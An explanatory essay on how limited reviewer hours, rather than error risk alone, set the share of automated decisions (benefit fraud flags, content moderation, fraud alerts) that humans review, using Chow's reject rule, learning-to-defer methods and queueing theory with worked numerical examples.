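# Reviewer capacity and the share of automated decisions that people check

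## How does a case get from an automated system to a human reviewer?

In an automated decision system with human review, software decides most cases and passes the rest to a human reviewer. A benefit agency may use such a system for claims, a bank for payments, a social media company for posts and a tax authority for returns. *Deferral* means passing a case to a human reviewer instead of letting the automated decision stand, and the *deferral rate* is the share of all cases that go to a reviewer.

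In principle, the share of automated decisions that people check depends on risk. The more likely or serious an error is, the stronger the case for human review. But reviewers can finish only so many cases in a week, and an organisation may simply send them as many as they can handle. The two arrangements can look the same from outside, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how cases reach reviewers.

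### A request for an advance

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait for their first payment, and those who need money sooner can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, paid 1.4 million advances totalling £0.8 billion in the financial year 2024–25, or roughly £570 each.

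Before DWP pays a Universal Credit advance, a machine learning model scores the request. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, the model uses characteristics of the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP trained it on the outcomes of earlier requests. If the score is above the *review threshold*, the case goes to a person. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, describes the model in the same way.

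A request below the threshold goes through unless one of DWP's other fraud controls catches it, and the money typically arrives the same day. A request above the threshold goes immediately to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines it. The model cannot decline requests. If the employee approves the request, the money typically arrives one day after it was made, as DWP found in its *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025). If the employee declines it, the claimant can appeal or make another request.

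DWP does not tell the employee the score or that the model made the referral. It also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so that the employee cannot treat a referral as a sign of guilt.

Some claimants above the threshold have done nothing wrong. A *false flag* is a legitimate case that an automated system marks as suspect. DWP can count its false flags only from its reviewers' decisions, and it treats a flag as correct if the reviewer refused payment. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, and by that measure those flags were correct only 0.58 times as often.

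France's family benefits fund, CNAF, scores people who already receive benefits and uses the scores to select some of them for further checks. It produces more than 13 million scores a month, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a campaign group that is challenging the algorithm in court. Once a model exists, scoring another million people takes little extra work, but checking another million takes far more staff time, so a queue forms between the score and the decision.

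DWP publishes almost nothing about its queue, but Facebook's researchers have published more about theirs. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator of the company's review operation, in which a "job" is the task of reviewing one piece of content. A job can start with a user's report or a classifier's flag, or split off from an earlier job, as when a report against a whole page produces separate jobs for the posts on it. The system sorts jobs into queues by language, region and suspected violation. A reviewer with the right skills takes the job at the top of a queue and then removes the post, leaves it up or hands the job to someone else.

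Cases sent for review and not yet finished make up the *backlog*. A *service level* is a promise about waiting, such as 90% of cases reviewed within two days. *Utilisation* is the share of reviewers' working time that arriving cases take up: in one of the examples in *QUEST*, reviewers had 1,660 hours available and faced 1,601 hours of jobs, a utilisation of 96.4%. (Waits grow long well before that figure reaches 100%, for reasons that queueing theory supplies.)

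Some cases reach a deadline before anyone opens them. What happens to them then is the *default outcome*, and somebody has to choose it, as with the threshold. An agency can hold a payment until a person has reviewed the case, or pay first and check afterwards. A platform can leave a post up or take it down while it waits for review. A post may also have a deadline that nobody set. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, use a model in which people view each post only for a limited time, after which a review can no longer prevent harm.

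### Two thresholds

DWP's model needs one threshold because DWP automates only approvals. An organisation that also automates refusals needs two. Cases that score below the lower one, the review threshold, pass automatically, cases that score above the upper one fail automatically, and people review the cases in between.

Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the upper part of this scheme. The company's systems may remove a post they rate as nearly certain to break the rules, and they rank less certain cases for the review teams. Lykouris and Weng conclude from two technical papers by the company's researchers that this practice amounts to a policy with two fixed thresholds.

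Posts with mid-range scores go to reviewers because the automated decision on them is most likely to be wrong. If a score near zero means a post is about as likely to be harmful as harmless, reviewers will often overturn the decision on posts that score near zero. They will nearly always confirm it on posts at either extreme, so time spent there is wasted. Lykouris and Weng accept this reasoning only where all types of post are equally unpredictable. A type's average score doesn't show how much its posts vary, and some types with averages far from zero vary so much that a reviewer would find more errors among them than among the borderline types.

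The design also appears outside social media. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) applies it to entity resolution, which means deciding whether two database records describe the same person or company. The system accepts confident matches, rejects clear non-matches and sends uncertain pairs to staff. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) applies it to legal clauses. One version of that system decided 98.6% of the test clauses by itself, with an error rate of 1.2% on those clauses, and deferred the other 1.4%. Overall accuracy improved only slightly, because the same software without a review band erred on only 1–3% of clauses.

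Widening the band means more reviews and fewer automated errors. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) finds that if a platform raises the threshold below which the software approves posts automatically, it misses more toxic posts but needs to hire fewer reviewers.

A case that lands in the band is not guaranteed a review, either. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said in an account updated in November 2024 that it prioritizes posts for review by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. A mild post with few viewers may wait for as long as worse ones keep arriving.

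### The ceiling

*Reviewer capacity* is the number of cases that the available reviewers can finish in a given period. Write $R$ for the number of reviewers, $c$ for the cases each can finish in a day and $N$ for the cases that arrive in a day. Then, over any long stretch,

$$\text{deferral rate} \;\le\; \frac{R \times c}{N}.$$

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 requests a day and has 40 reviewers who each finish 20 reviews a day. They can review 800 requests a day, so the ceiling is 8%. The agency can flag more than that for a while, but a backlog builds up. If the threshold is set so that the software flags 10% of requests, 1,000 arrive for review each day and the backlog grows by 200. After thirty working days it reaches 6,000, which is seven and a half days' work for the whole team, and a claimant flagged on day thirty-one waits that long for a review. To stop the backlog from growing,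 the agency can hire more reviewers or raise the threshold, or the reviewers can work faster. Otherwise, cases can run out of time and take the default outcome. If requests double to 20,000 a day with the same staff, the ceiling drops to 4%, even though each request is as risky as before.

The formula slightly overstates how many cases an agency can review. Makhijani and colleagues note that productive hours often fall short of scheduled hours, so $c$ should be based on time spent on cases. Random checks like DWP's also use up reviews, so an agency should subtract them before setting a threshold.

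On the largest platforms, people can review only a very small share of posts. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for April to June 2023, which are dated but show the scale: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. If every reviewer worked eight hours a day without a break, every day of the month, and spent 30 seconds on each post, each would review 960 posts a day. Together they would review 14.4 million of the 2 billion new posts each day. That is at most 0.72%, and reviewing every post would have required each reviewer to check more than four a second.

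Most posts need no reviewer, so that number alone doesn't show a shortage. Makhijani and colleagues report that hate speech made up 0.10–0.11% of content views in the third quarter of 2020. That figure counts views rather than posts, and hate speech is one violation among many, but a platform that can review less than 1% of posts could conceivably have reviewers to spare. Whether it does depends on how many cases deserve a review.

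A case deserves a review if the review avoids more expected loss than it costs. The *value of one more review* is the expected loss avoided by reviewing the next case in line, minus the cost of that review. Economists call it a shadow price. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that over three years DWP staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, and that this saved the department less than £5 million directly. Each rejection therefore saved at most about £700 on average. Suppose, using made-up figures for the chance of fraud and the cost of review, that the next request below the threshold has a one-in-twenty chance of being fraudulent, and that a review would catch the fraud and cost £20 in staff time. At £700 per fraudulent request, the review avoids an expected loss of £35, so its value is £15, before subtracting the harm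 to an honest claimant who has to wait.

*Binding capacity* means that more cases deserve review than the reviewers can handle. Some cases where review would have a positive value, like that £15, then fall below the threshold and go unreviewed. The reviewers' available hours, rather than risk, determine the threshold.

### How to tell whether hours set the threshold

The claim at issue is that reviewer hours routinely do more than the likelihood and seriousness of error to determine which automated decisions a person checks. In theory, either reviewer capacity or the filter that selects cases can come first. Raghu, Blumer, Corrado and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, start from a fixed budget of human effort and ask which cases should get it. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that, when human decisions are limited, the best rule sends a case to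 a person if the person's expected advantage over the model exceeds a threshold, which depends on the limit. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* instead derives the number of reviewers from the filter.

The clearest support for the claim would be a record that someone set the number of flags to match the number of reviewers. An auditor might find that a team of ten could clear 500 alerts a week and that a manager tuned the software to produce 500. But if the manager first worked out that 500 alerts deserved review and then hired ten people, the file would contain the same two numbers even though the risk had determined the staffing. Makhijani and colleagues come close to supplying such a record. They chose thresholds by simulation because the effective use of review capacity depends on them. The supply of reviewers therefore entered the calculation at Facebook, though it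 need not have decided the result. DWP's case is harder still to interpret, because only one of its reasons for rejecting universal checks concerns staff time. It used to require every claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance, in effect a deferral rate of 100%. It now says universal checks would be inefficient for the department and would burden honest claimants.

If the review rate changes with staffing or volume while risk stays the same, that is also evidence that capacity affects the rate. For example, if half the reviewers leave and the share of cases reviewed halves, with the same mix of cases coming in, it is hard to see what else could have caused the drop. But surges in volume often bring riskier cases too. Trendall cites a National Audit Office count of suspected fraudulent claims that reached 100,000 in about a year and a half after DWP opened online applications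 for advances. A change in the review rate over that period could have come from either the volume of cases or their risk.

If checking some of the unreviewed cases would be worth more than it costs, reviewer capacity is limiting the number of checks, whatever the organisation says about its policy. Measuring this requires someone to review a sample of cases from below the threshold. DWP does so, partly to monitor the fraud that its model misses. It reports that reviewers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among flagged requests as in a comparison sample drawn from both low-risk and high-risk requests. That ratio compares averages, but the value of one more review depends on the requests just under the threshold. Even if a model is far better than chance overall, those requests may or may not be worth checking.

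The claim would be weakened if the threshold stayed the same when staff numbers changed, and the backlog or the hiring budget changed instead. Idle reviewers would also be strong evidence against it, because they could take the next case and evidently nobody thinks it worth sending. Plans that set the number of reviews first and then work out the staff needed would count against it too. DWP's *DMA Options Analysis* (2025) does something like this. It compares ways to run Targeted Case Review, a programme of checks on Universal Credit claims, and starts with a target of about 4 million reviewed cases, tied to goals for reducing fraud and error. One criterion the options have to meet is the ability to scale up to the capacity required.

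A short queue is weak evidence that there are enough reviewers. The one-day delay on flagged advances might mean that DWP has enough staff to review every request that deserves it, or that DWP raised the threshold for flagging until its staff could keep up. In the second case, the requests no longer flagged would be among those paid the same day. The number of requests DWP refers would help to show which explanation is right, but it is one of the figures DWP withholds.

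## Where would the threshold sit if only error risk mattered, and where do limited hours put it?

An organisation with unlimited reviewers would still not send every case to a person, because reviews cost money. The rule for choosing which cases to review comes from early work on machines that read printed text. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the best way to handle characters distorted by worn print or noise in the reading device. The machine could name a character or reject it, and a rejection corresponds to a deferral. Chow weighted each possible outcome, whether an error, a rejection or a correct reading, and chose the rule with the lowest expected loss.

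Write $p$ for the probability that the automated decision on a case is wrong, $L$ for the cost of an error and $k$ for the cost of a review. If the decision stands, the expected loss is $pL$. If a reviewer who is always right takes the case, the loss is $k$. So the case should go to a reviewer when

$$pL > k, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{k}{L}.$$

Under Chow's reject rule, if declining to answer is a fifth as bad as making an error, a machine that chooses between two labels should answer only when it is more than 80% sure of one of them. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether the machine is 88% or 96% sure.

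The rule doesn't depend on the number of reviewers or the number of cases. If twice as many cases arrive with the same mix, the number of reviews doubles and the deferral rate doesn't change.

### Ten thousand cases a day

Suppose an agency uses software to decide 10,000 cases a day (the figures are made up). The decision has a 40% chance of being wrong in 500 cases, a 15% chance in 1,500 and a 1% chance in the remaining 8,000. An error costs \$200, a review costs \$10, and reviewers are always right. With no reviews, the agency would average 505 errors a day, at a cost of \$101,000.

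The risk rule puts the threshold at 10/200, or 5%. Reviewing a case with a 40% chance of error avoids an expected loss of \$80, and reviewing a 15% case avoids \$30, so both justify the \$10 cost of a review. Reviewing a 1% case avoids only \$2. The agency should therefore review 2,000 cases a day, a deferral rate of 20%. That leaves 80 errors, all among the 1% cases, and reduces the combined daily cost of errors and reviews to \$36,000.

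But the agency has only twenty reviewers. Each spends six hours a day on cases and finishes six an hour, so together they can review 720 cases, or 7.2% of the total. To choose them, the agency should rank all cases by expected benefit, $pL - k$, and work down the list until the hours run out. No other choice of 720 does better. If a reviewer took a case worth \$20 while a case worth \$70 went unreviewed, the agency could swap them and gain \$50. (If some reviews take longer than others, the agency should rank by benefit per hour instead: six ten-minute reviews worth \$20 each gain more than a one-hour review worth \$70.)

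In symbols, the agency reviews a case when

$$pL - k > v, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{k + v}{L},$$

where $v$ is the value of one more review, or zero if that value is negative. When there are enough reviewers for every case that deserves one, $v$ is zero and the formula reduces to Chow's rule. When there aren't, $v$ acts like an extra charge on each review, just high enough to bring the number of reviews down to what the staff can do.

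Here the reviewers take all 500 of the 40% cases and have time for 220 of the 1,500 at 15%. The next case in line is another 15% case, so one more review is worth \$30 minus \$10, or \$20. The threshold is now (10 + 20)/200, or 15%. The agency can expect 192 errors a day among the 1,280 cases worth reviewing that don't get reviewed, plus the 80 that would remain even under the risk rule, for a total of 272. The shortage of reviewers costs the agency \$25,600 a day (1,280 times \$20).

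Only 220 of the 1,500 cases with a score of 15% get a reviewer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) show in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that an optimal rule may have to choose at random among cases exactly on the threshold. Random selection gives each of these cases about a 15% chance of review. Two people with identical claims can therefore get different treatment even though their risk is the same.

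Now suppose that 20,000 cases arrive each day, in the same mix, and that the staff stays the same.

| | Reviews a day | Deferral rate | Threshold | Value of one more review | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cases, risk rule | 2,000 | 20% | 5% | −\$8 | 80 |
| 10,000 cases, twenty reviewers | 720 | 7.2% | 15% | \$20 | 272 |
| 20,000 cases, risk rule | 4,000 | 20% | 5% | −\$8 | 160 |
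| 20,000 cases, twenty reviewers | 720 | 3.6% | 40% | \$70 | 722 |

There are now 1,000 cases with a 40% chance of error, more than the reviewers can finish, so they check none of the 15% cases. The threshold rises to 40%, and one more review is worth \$70. The second 10,000 cases add 505 errors, and the reviewers can offset only 55 of them, by moving 220 reviews from 15% cases to 40% cases.

The value of one more review falls as an agency adds staff. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's 1970 result that, on a plot of errors against rejections, the slope at any point equals the threshold. At the original volume, each of the first 500 reviews prevents 0.4 errors on average, each of the next 1,500 prevents 0.15, and each one after that prevents 0.01. The 720 reviews prevent 233 errors, so each is worth about \$55 on average after its cost. An agency that used this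 average to decide whether to hire would value the next review at nearly three times the \$20 it is worth.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a more general version, in which several people and models share the work. Each case should go to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy on it after subtracting a charge for their time, which the paper also calls a shadow price. Their limits are quotas that must be filled, whereas the agency's 720 is a maximum, and this matters when reviewers are plentiful. If a policy required the agency to review 30% of its original 10,000 cases, reviewers would have to take 1,000 cases at 1%, and the agency would lose \$8 on each.

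### The same threshold for different reasons

The agency's 15% threshold could result from having twenty reviewers and a \$10 review, or from applying the risk rule when a review costs \$30. An outsider who knew only the threshold could not tell which. Franc and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. They compare a system that incurs a penalty for each case it sends to a person with one that must decide a fixed share of cases itself, and with one that must keep its error rate below a target. In all three, the best rule sends cases above some threshold to a person and decides the rest automatically, but the threshold is set differently in each.

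Chow's 1957 paper covered both a cost of rejection and a fixed rate of rejection. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, argue that a cap on the rate suits organisations that can't put an exact cost on a review but are limited by how quickly people can process cases. When the cost of a review is known, the threshold follows from the costs alone, but a cap makes it harder to find because someone has to estimate how many cases will score above each possible threshold. This requires a sample of recent cases, though nobody needs to know the right decision on them. The estimate goes out of date if the mix of cases changes.

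As the table shows, a change in volume helps to tell whether the cost of review or the limit on hours sets the threshold. A change in the cost of an error does too. If an error cost the agency \$1,200 instead of \$200, even a case with a 1% chance of error would carry an expected loss of \$12, and the risk rule would send all 10,000 cases to reviewers. With twenty reviewers, the agency would still review the same number as before, and the threshold would stay at 15%, but the value of one more review would rise from \$20 to \$170. So if an agency decides that its errors are six times as serious as it thought and its deferral rate doesn't change, limited hours are probably setting the threshold.

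### What a better model changes

A better model can change which cases people review without changing how many they review. Suppose a new model separates the 1,500 cases at 15% into 300 with a 59% chance of error and 1,200 with a 4% chance. The expected number of errors before review is still 505. Under the risk rule, the agency could cut its reviews from 2,000 to 800, because the 4% cases fall below the 5% threshold. With twenty reviewers, it would still do 720 reviews, but they would now cover the 300 cases at 59% and 420 of the 500 at 40%. Errors that stand would fall from 272 to 160. The value of one more review would rise to \$70, because the next case would have a 40% chance of error.

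A model could also improve by making fewer mistakes. If the chance of error halved in every group, 2,000 cases would still be worth reviewing and reviewers would still reach 720, but one more review would be worth only \$5. The deferral rate stays at 7.2% in both examples. It would drop only if the model became so good that fewer than 720 cases were worth reviewing. A better model may therefore justify its price even if the number of reviews doesn't fall.

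Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. Some mistakes in the estimates do less harm when reviewers' hours set the limit. If a model reported 6% for every case whose true chance of error was 1%, the risk rule would send all 10,000 cases to reviewers, and 8,000 of those reviews would be wasted. With limited hours, the twenty reviewers would still see the same cases as before, because the order of the cases hasn't changed. Franc and colleagues show that a score that ranks the cases correctly is enough to choose which ones to review.

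### Reviewers who differ

The example assumes that the twenty reviewers never make mistakes. If they were wrong on a fraction $q$ of the cases they review, the expected benefit of a review would be $(p - q)L - k$. With $q$ at 12%, reviewing a case with $p$ at 15% would avoid an expected loss of only \$6 and cost \$10. Only the 500 cases with $p$ at 40% would then be worth reviewing. The reviewers would have time for 220 more, so the agency would have too many reviewers instead of too few.

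Real reviewers also differ, and one may be good at cases that another gets wrong. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that estimate how likely a person and the software each are to be right about a case, and send it to the one with the better chance. Most of these methods ignore workload, so if one reviewer were better than the software and all her colleagues at everything, they would send every case to her.

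In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) introduced the "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework" (DeCCaF), a method that limits how many cases each reviewer gets. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent, a second model estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge the case correctly, and a solver uses these estimates to assign the cases. The second model can learn from past cases that only one reviewer looked at, so an organisation can train it on ordinary work records.

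The limits form a capacity matrix $H$, with a row for each batch of cases, such as a day's work, and a column for each reviewer. The entry $H_{b,j}$ is the number of cases in batch $b$ that reviewer $j$ can handle. For two days and three reviewers it might be

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 36 & 36 & 0 \\ 36 & 18 & 36 \end{pmatrix},$$

if the third reviewer has the first day off and the second reviewer works half of the second day. The batches matter because a workload that balances over a month can still be impossible on a particular Tuesday. DeCCaF uses the matrix only when it assigns cases, so a change in the rota doesn't require new training.

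For each batch, the solver looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions:

$$\max_{A} \sum_{i} \sum_{a} \hat{P}(\text{correct} \mid x_i, a)\, A_{i,a}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the information about case $i$, and $A_{i,a}$ is 1 if the case goes to decision-maker $a$ (a reviewer or the software) and 0 otherwise. The published equation has a minimum where the text describes a maximum. Each case must go to exactly one decision-maker, and each reviewer $j$ must receive exactly $H_{b,j}$ cases, although Alves and colleagues note that $H_{b,j}$ can be an upper limit instead.

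Assigning the whole batch at once helps. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right about the first case and a 90% chance on the second, Ben's chances are 90% and 60%, and each has time for one case. A system that took the cases in order would give the first to Ana, because she is better at it, and the second to Ben. They would get 1.55 cases right on average. If Ben takes the first case and Ana the second, the average rises to 1.80.

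DeCCaF accounts for costs in training by weighting each past case by the cost of getting it wrong. This works for decisions about one case at a time. But when cases compete for the same reviewer, an improvement of ten percentage points adds the same amount to the sum above whether a case has a lot at stake or a little. Ranking by $pL - k$ would account for that difference. Alves and colleagues propose future work that estimates costs directly for problems such as transaction fraud, where the amount varies from case to case.

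### How DeCCaF performed

Alves and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, based on anonymised real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model first flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF then divided these alerts among the classifier and nine analysts. The analysts were synthetic too, because no large public dataset recorded the decisions of several experts. Each was a formula whose chance of error depended on the details of the application.

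The tests covered two alert rates and three ways of weighting the refusal of an honest applicant against the acceptance of a fraudster, with 25 variations of each combination. In the middle weighting, a missed fraud counted about 17.5 times as much as a wrongful refusal. With that weighting and the lower alert rate, refusing every flagged application produced errors equivalent to 4.79 missed frauds per 100 alerts. The figure was 4.58 for the classifier alone, 4.0 for random assignment and 3.4 for DeCCaF. It was 3.63 for an older learning-to-defer method, which sent each case to the best-scoring analyst who still had capacity.

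Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than the older method in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, where wrongful refusals had the lowest cost and there were the fewest alerts, it did no better than random assignment. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from assigning whole batches, because the two methods also estimated the analysts' accuracy differently. Analysts who follow a formula may also be easier to predict than human analysts.

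The experiments have a larger limitation on the question of who gets a review at all. The analysts received about nine-tenths of the alerts by design, so their time was never scarce as it is for the twenty reviewers. Most of the selection happened earlier, when a model chose which applications to flag. At the lower alert rate, that model caught 52.1% of the fraud in the months when it was in use, and no method of sharing out alerts could recover the rest. Alves and colleagues set its threshold by a target for false flags, 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. They say such models are common in practice because human capacity is limited, which supports the idea that hours shape thresholds, but they don't measure this effect.

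They also warn that the method could be unfair to good analysts. If the hardest cases go to the best analyst, her error rate may rise and her employer may conclude that she has got worse. They propose occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and comparing the analysts on those.

Later work has relaxed some of DeCCaF's assumptions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a reviewer's accuracy vary with the amount of work already done. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) also penalise each deferral for the delay it causes, so the threshold moves with the backlog. Wu and colleagues estimate how good each person or model is as work proceeds, instead of from past records. Their system tracks how far each one is over quota and makes those over it less likely to get the next case. In one test, it divided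 noisy images between a human annotator and a neural network and made fewer errors than random assignment at every split tested. Both this system and DeCCaF take the limits on each reviewer's or model's share of the work as given, as when a hospital has a policy of leaving 90% of cases to software, so neither helps an organisation decide how much reviewer time to buy.

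## Why do waits grow long before reviewers are fully busy?

The agency's twenty reviewers can finish 720 cases a day, but if the agency sent them that many on average, the queue would tend to grow without limit. Cases arrive unevenly, and some take longer than others. Reviewers sit idle when few cases arrive in the morning, and they can't use that time for cases that arrive in the afternoon. When many arrive at once, a queue forms, and the team needs spare time later to clear it.

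Little's law links the length of the queue to the wait. If $\lambda$ is the average number of cases that arrive each day, $W$ the average number of days from arrival to completion and $B$ the average backlog, then

$$B = \lambda W.$$

A case counts toward the backlog every day it stays open, so if 600 cases arrive each day and each stays open for three days, the backlog is 1,800. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds whatever order reviewers take the cases in and however much the cases vary, as long as the backlog isn't growing or shrinking over the long run. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) looks back on Little's 1961 proof and the law's later uses.

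### One reviewer

Suppose one reviewer needs 10 minutes per case on average. The standard single-server model assumes that cases arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. A new case then finds $B$ unfinished cases ahead of it on average. Each of those needs another 10 minutes on average, and so does the new case, so $W = 10(B + 1)$ minutes. By Little's law $B$ equals $\lambda W$, with $\lambda$ now counted per minute, and $10\lambda$ is the reviewer's utilisation, $\rho$. Therefore

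$$W = 10 + \rho W, \qquad \text{or} \qquad W = \frac{10}{1-\rho}.$$

| Utilisation | Mean time to completion | Average backlog | Spare time per hour | Time to absorb an extra hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 minutes | 4 cases | 12 minutes | 5 hours |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 9 cases | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| 95% | 200 minutes | 19 cases | 3 minutes | 20 hours |
| 99% | 1,000 minutes | 99 cases | 36 seconds | 100 hours |

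The time to completion rises so steeply because it depends on the reviewer's spare time, which shrinks much faster than utilisation grows. If a burst of arrivals puts a reviewer an hour behind at 80% utilisation, the reviewer has 12 spare minutes in each hour and catches up in five hours. At 99% utilisation, catching up takes a hundred hours, and more bursts will arrive in that time. If the reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, a ten-minute task would then take nearly three working days, on average, from arrival to completion.

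Irregular arrivals and review times cause all of this waiting. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the average wait before a review starts would halve. If cases also arrived exactly every 10.1 minutes, the reviewer would be busy 99% of the time and no case would wait.

Makhijani and colleagues found a similar jump when they simulated a change at Facebook. Moving one queue of posts to reviewers in Texas increased the workload by 3% and raised utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. Spare time fell from 59 hours to 7, and the average time to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

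### Teams

A team that shares one queue copes better, because a long case holds up only one reviewer while the others carry on. The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang, gives the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy and has to wait. Let $a$ be the load, meaning the number of reviewers the work would occupy if none of them were ever idle. If 600 ten-minute cases arrive in an hour, for example, they bring 100 hours of work, so $a$ is 100. With $R$ reviewers and utilisation $\rho = a/R$, the probability of waiting is

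$$C(R,a) = \frac{\dfrac{a^R}{R!}}{(1-\rho)\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{R-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^R}{R!}}.$$

The average wait before a review starts, including cases that don't wait, is $C(R,a)$ times the average review time, divided by $R - a$. At 90% utilisation, with reviews that average ten minutes, this wait is 90 minutes for one reviewer, just under 7 minutes for a team of ten and about 13 seconds for a team of a hundred.

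Nobody needs to evaluate the formula to get a rough staffing figure. If there were always a free reviewer, the number at work would vary around $a$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a}$, so the reserve should be of about that size. This is the square-root staffing rule:

$$R = a + \beta\sqrt{a}.$$

The manager chooses $\beta$ according to how much waiting is acceptable. As van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain, the share of cases that wait in a large team depends only on $\beta$. They give the limit that Halfin and Whitt derived,

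$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta\,\Phi(\beta)}{\varphi(\beta)}\right)^{-1},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. With $\beta$ at 1 this comes to 22%. A load worth 100 reviewers therefore needs about 110 if roughly 22% of cases are to wait at all. (The exact Erlang C figure for 110 reviewers is about 24%.) With 105 reviewers about half the cases would wait, and with 120 about 3%. Erlang had already studied staffing on this scale, according to *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017), long before Halfin and Whitt put it in its modern form.

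Because the reserve grows with the square root of the load, a large team needs a proportionally smaller reserve. A load of 100 needs ten extra reviewers, or 10%, while a load of 10,000 needs a hundred, or 1%. If the agency split a load of 100 equally among ten specialist teams, each would need three or four extra reviewers, for a total of 130 to 140 people instead of 110. The small teams need more people because a reviewer in one can be idle while cases wait in another. A shared queue prevents this, but only if every reviewer can handle every case. Someone who reads only Portuguese, for example, can't help with a rush of posts in Tamil.

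The formula leaves out some features of real review operations. *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) notes that the formula covers only one type of case and one type of server, and assumes that nobody gives up waiting. Makhijani and colleagues built their simulator partly because Facebook's arrival rates change over time and don't match the supply of reviewers. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) addresses another problem, which is that forecasts can be wrong. If a manager expects a load of 100 and employs 110 reviewers, a load of 115 is more than they can handle.

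For the agency's twenty reviewers, the rule gives a load of 16, since 16 plus its square root is 20. At that load they would receive 576 cases a day instead of the 720 they could handle at full capacity, and about a quarter of the cases would wait. But an agency that promises a decision within days doesn't need to start most reviews immediately. It could send 706 cases a day, which would keep reviewers busy 98% of the time, and the average wait would still be only about 22 minutes of working time. Random arrivals can cause waits of days for a lone specialist, but if a team of twenty takes weeks to reach a case, it has probably been receiving more cases than it can finish.

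### More cases than the team can finish

When the load equals or exceeds the number of reviewers, the Erlang C formula no longer applies, because the backlog never settles at an average. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, makes this point about AI agents that have to refer some actions to a human operator. The rule for when an agent refers an action also determines how many referrals arrive, so Besanson argues that it can't be set independently of staffing.

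Suppose the agency sends 1,000 cases a day to the team that can finish 720. The backlog grows by 280 a day and reaches 8,400 after 30 days. A case that joins the queue then has nearly 12 days of work ahead of it.

If arrivals fall to 600 a day, the team can also review 120 old cases a day and needs another 70 days to clear the backlog. The reviewers remain fully busy throughout, even though new arrivals would take up only 83% of their time. Halfway through, a new case still waits almost six days. A month of overload has therefore disrupted a hundred days of work, or 72,000 cases. If arrivals had fallen only to 700 a day, clearing the backlog would have taken 420 days. If the agency borrowed ten more reviewers when arrivals fell to 600, it could clear the backlog in under 18 days.

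A backlog of this kind built up in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives posts by selected users an extra human review before the company removes them. In its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to examine its moderation decisions, found that decisions took more than five days on average. The Board linked the delay to a backlog and noted that the volume of posts may exceed Meta's review capacity. It asked Meta to provide enough reviewers for the posts selected for review. In a March 2023 update to its post *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021), Meta promised changes to help reduce the backlog and speed up reviews.

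Reviewer hours don't always determine how many cases go to review. In Meta's cross-check program, lists determined which posts got extra review, and the wait grew when there were too many posts for the staff. The Oversight Board also wanted a separate workflow for posts that matter for human rights, so that they wouldn't compete with business partners' posts for reviewers. Splitting the queue would make review somewhat less efficient, but it would protect the posts in the smaller queue.

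### What a service level promises

A service level of 90% within two days sets no limit on the other 10% of cases, which could take three days or three hundred. An average gives even less information about the longest waits. For the lone reviewer at 90% utilisation, cases take 100 minutes on average, but half are finished within 69 minutes, one in ten takes more than 230, and one in a hundred takes more than 460.

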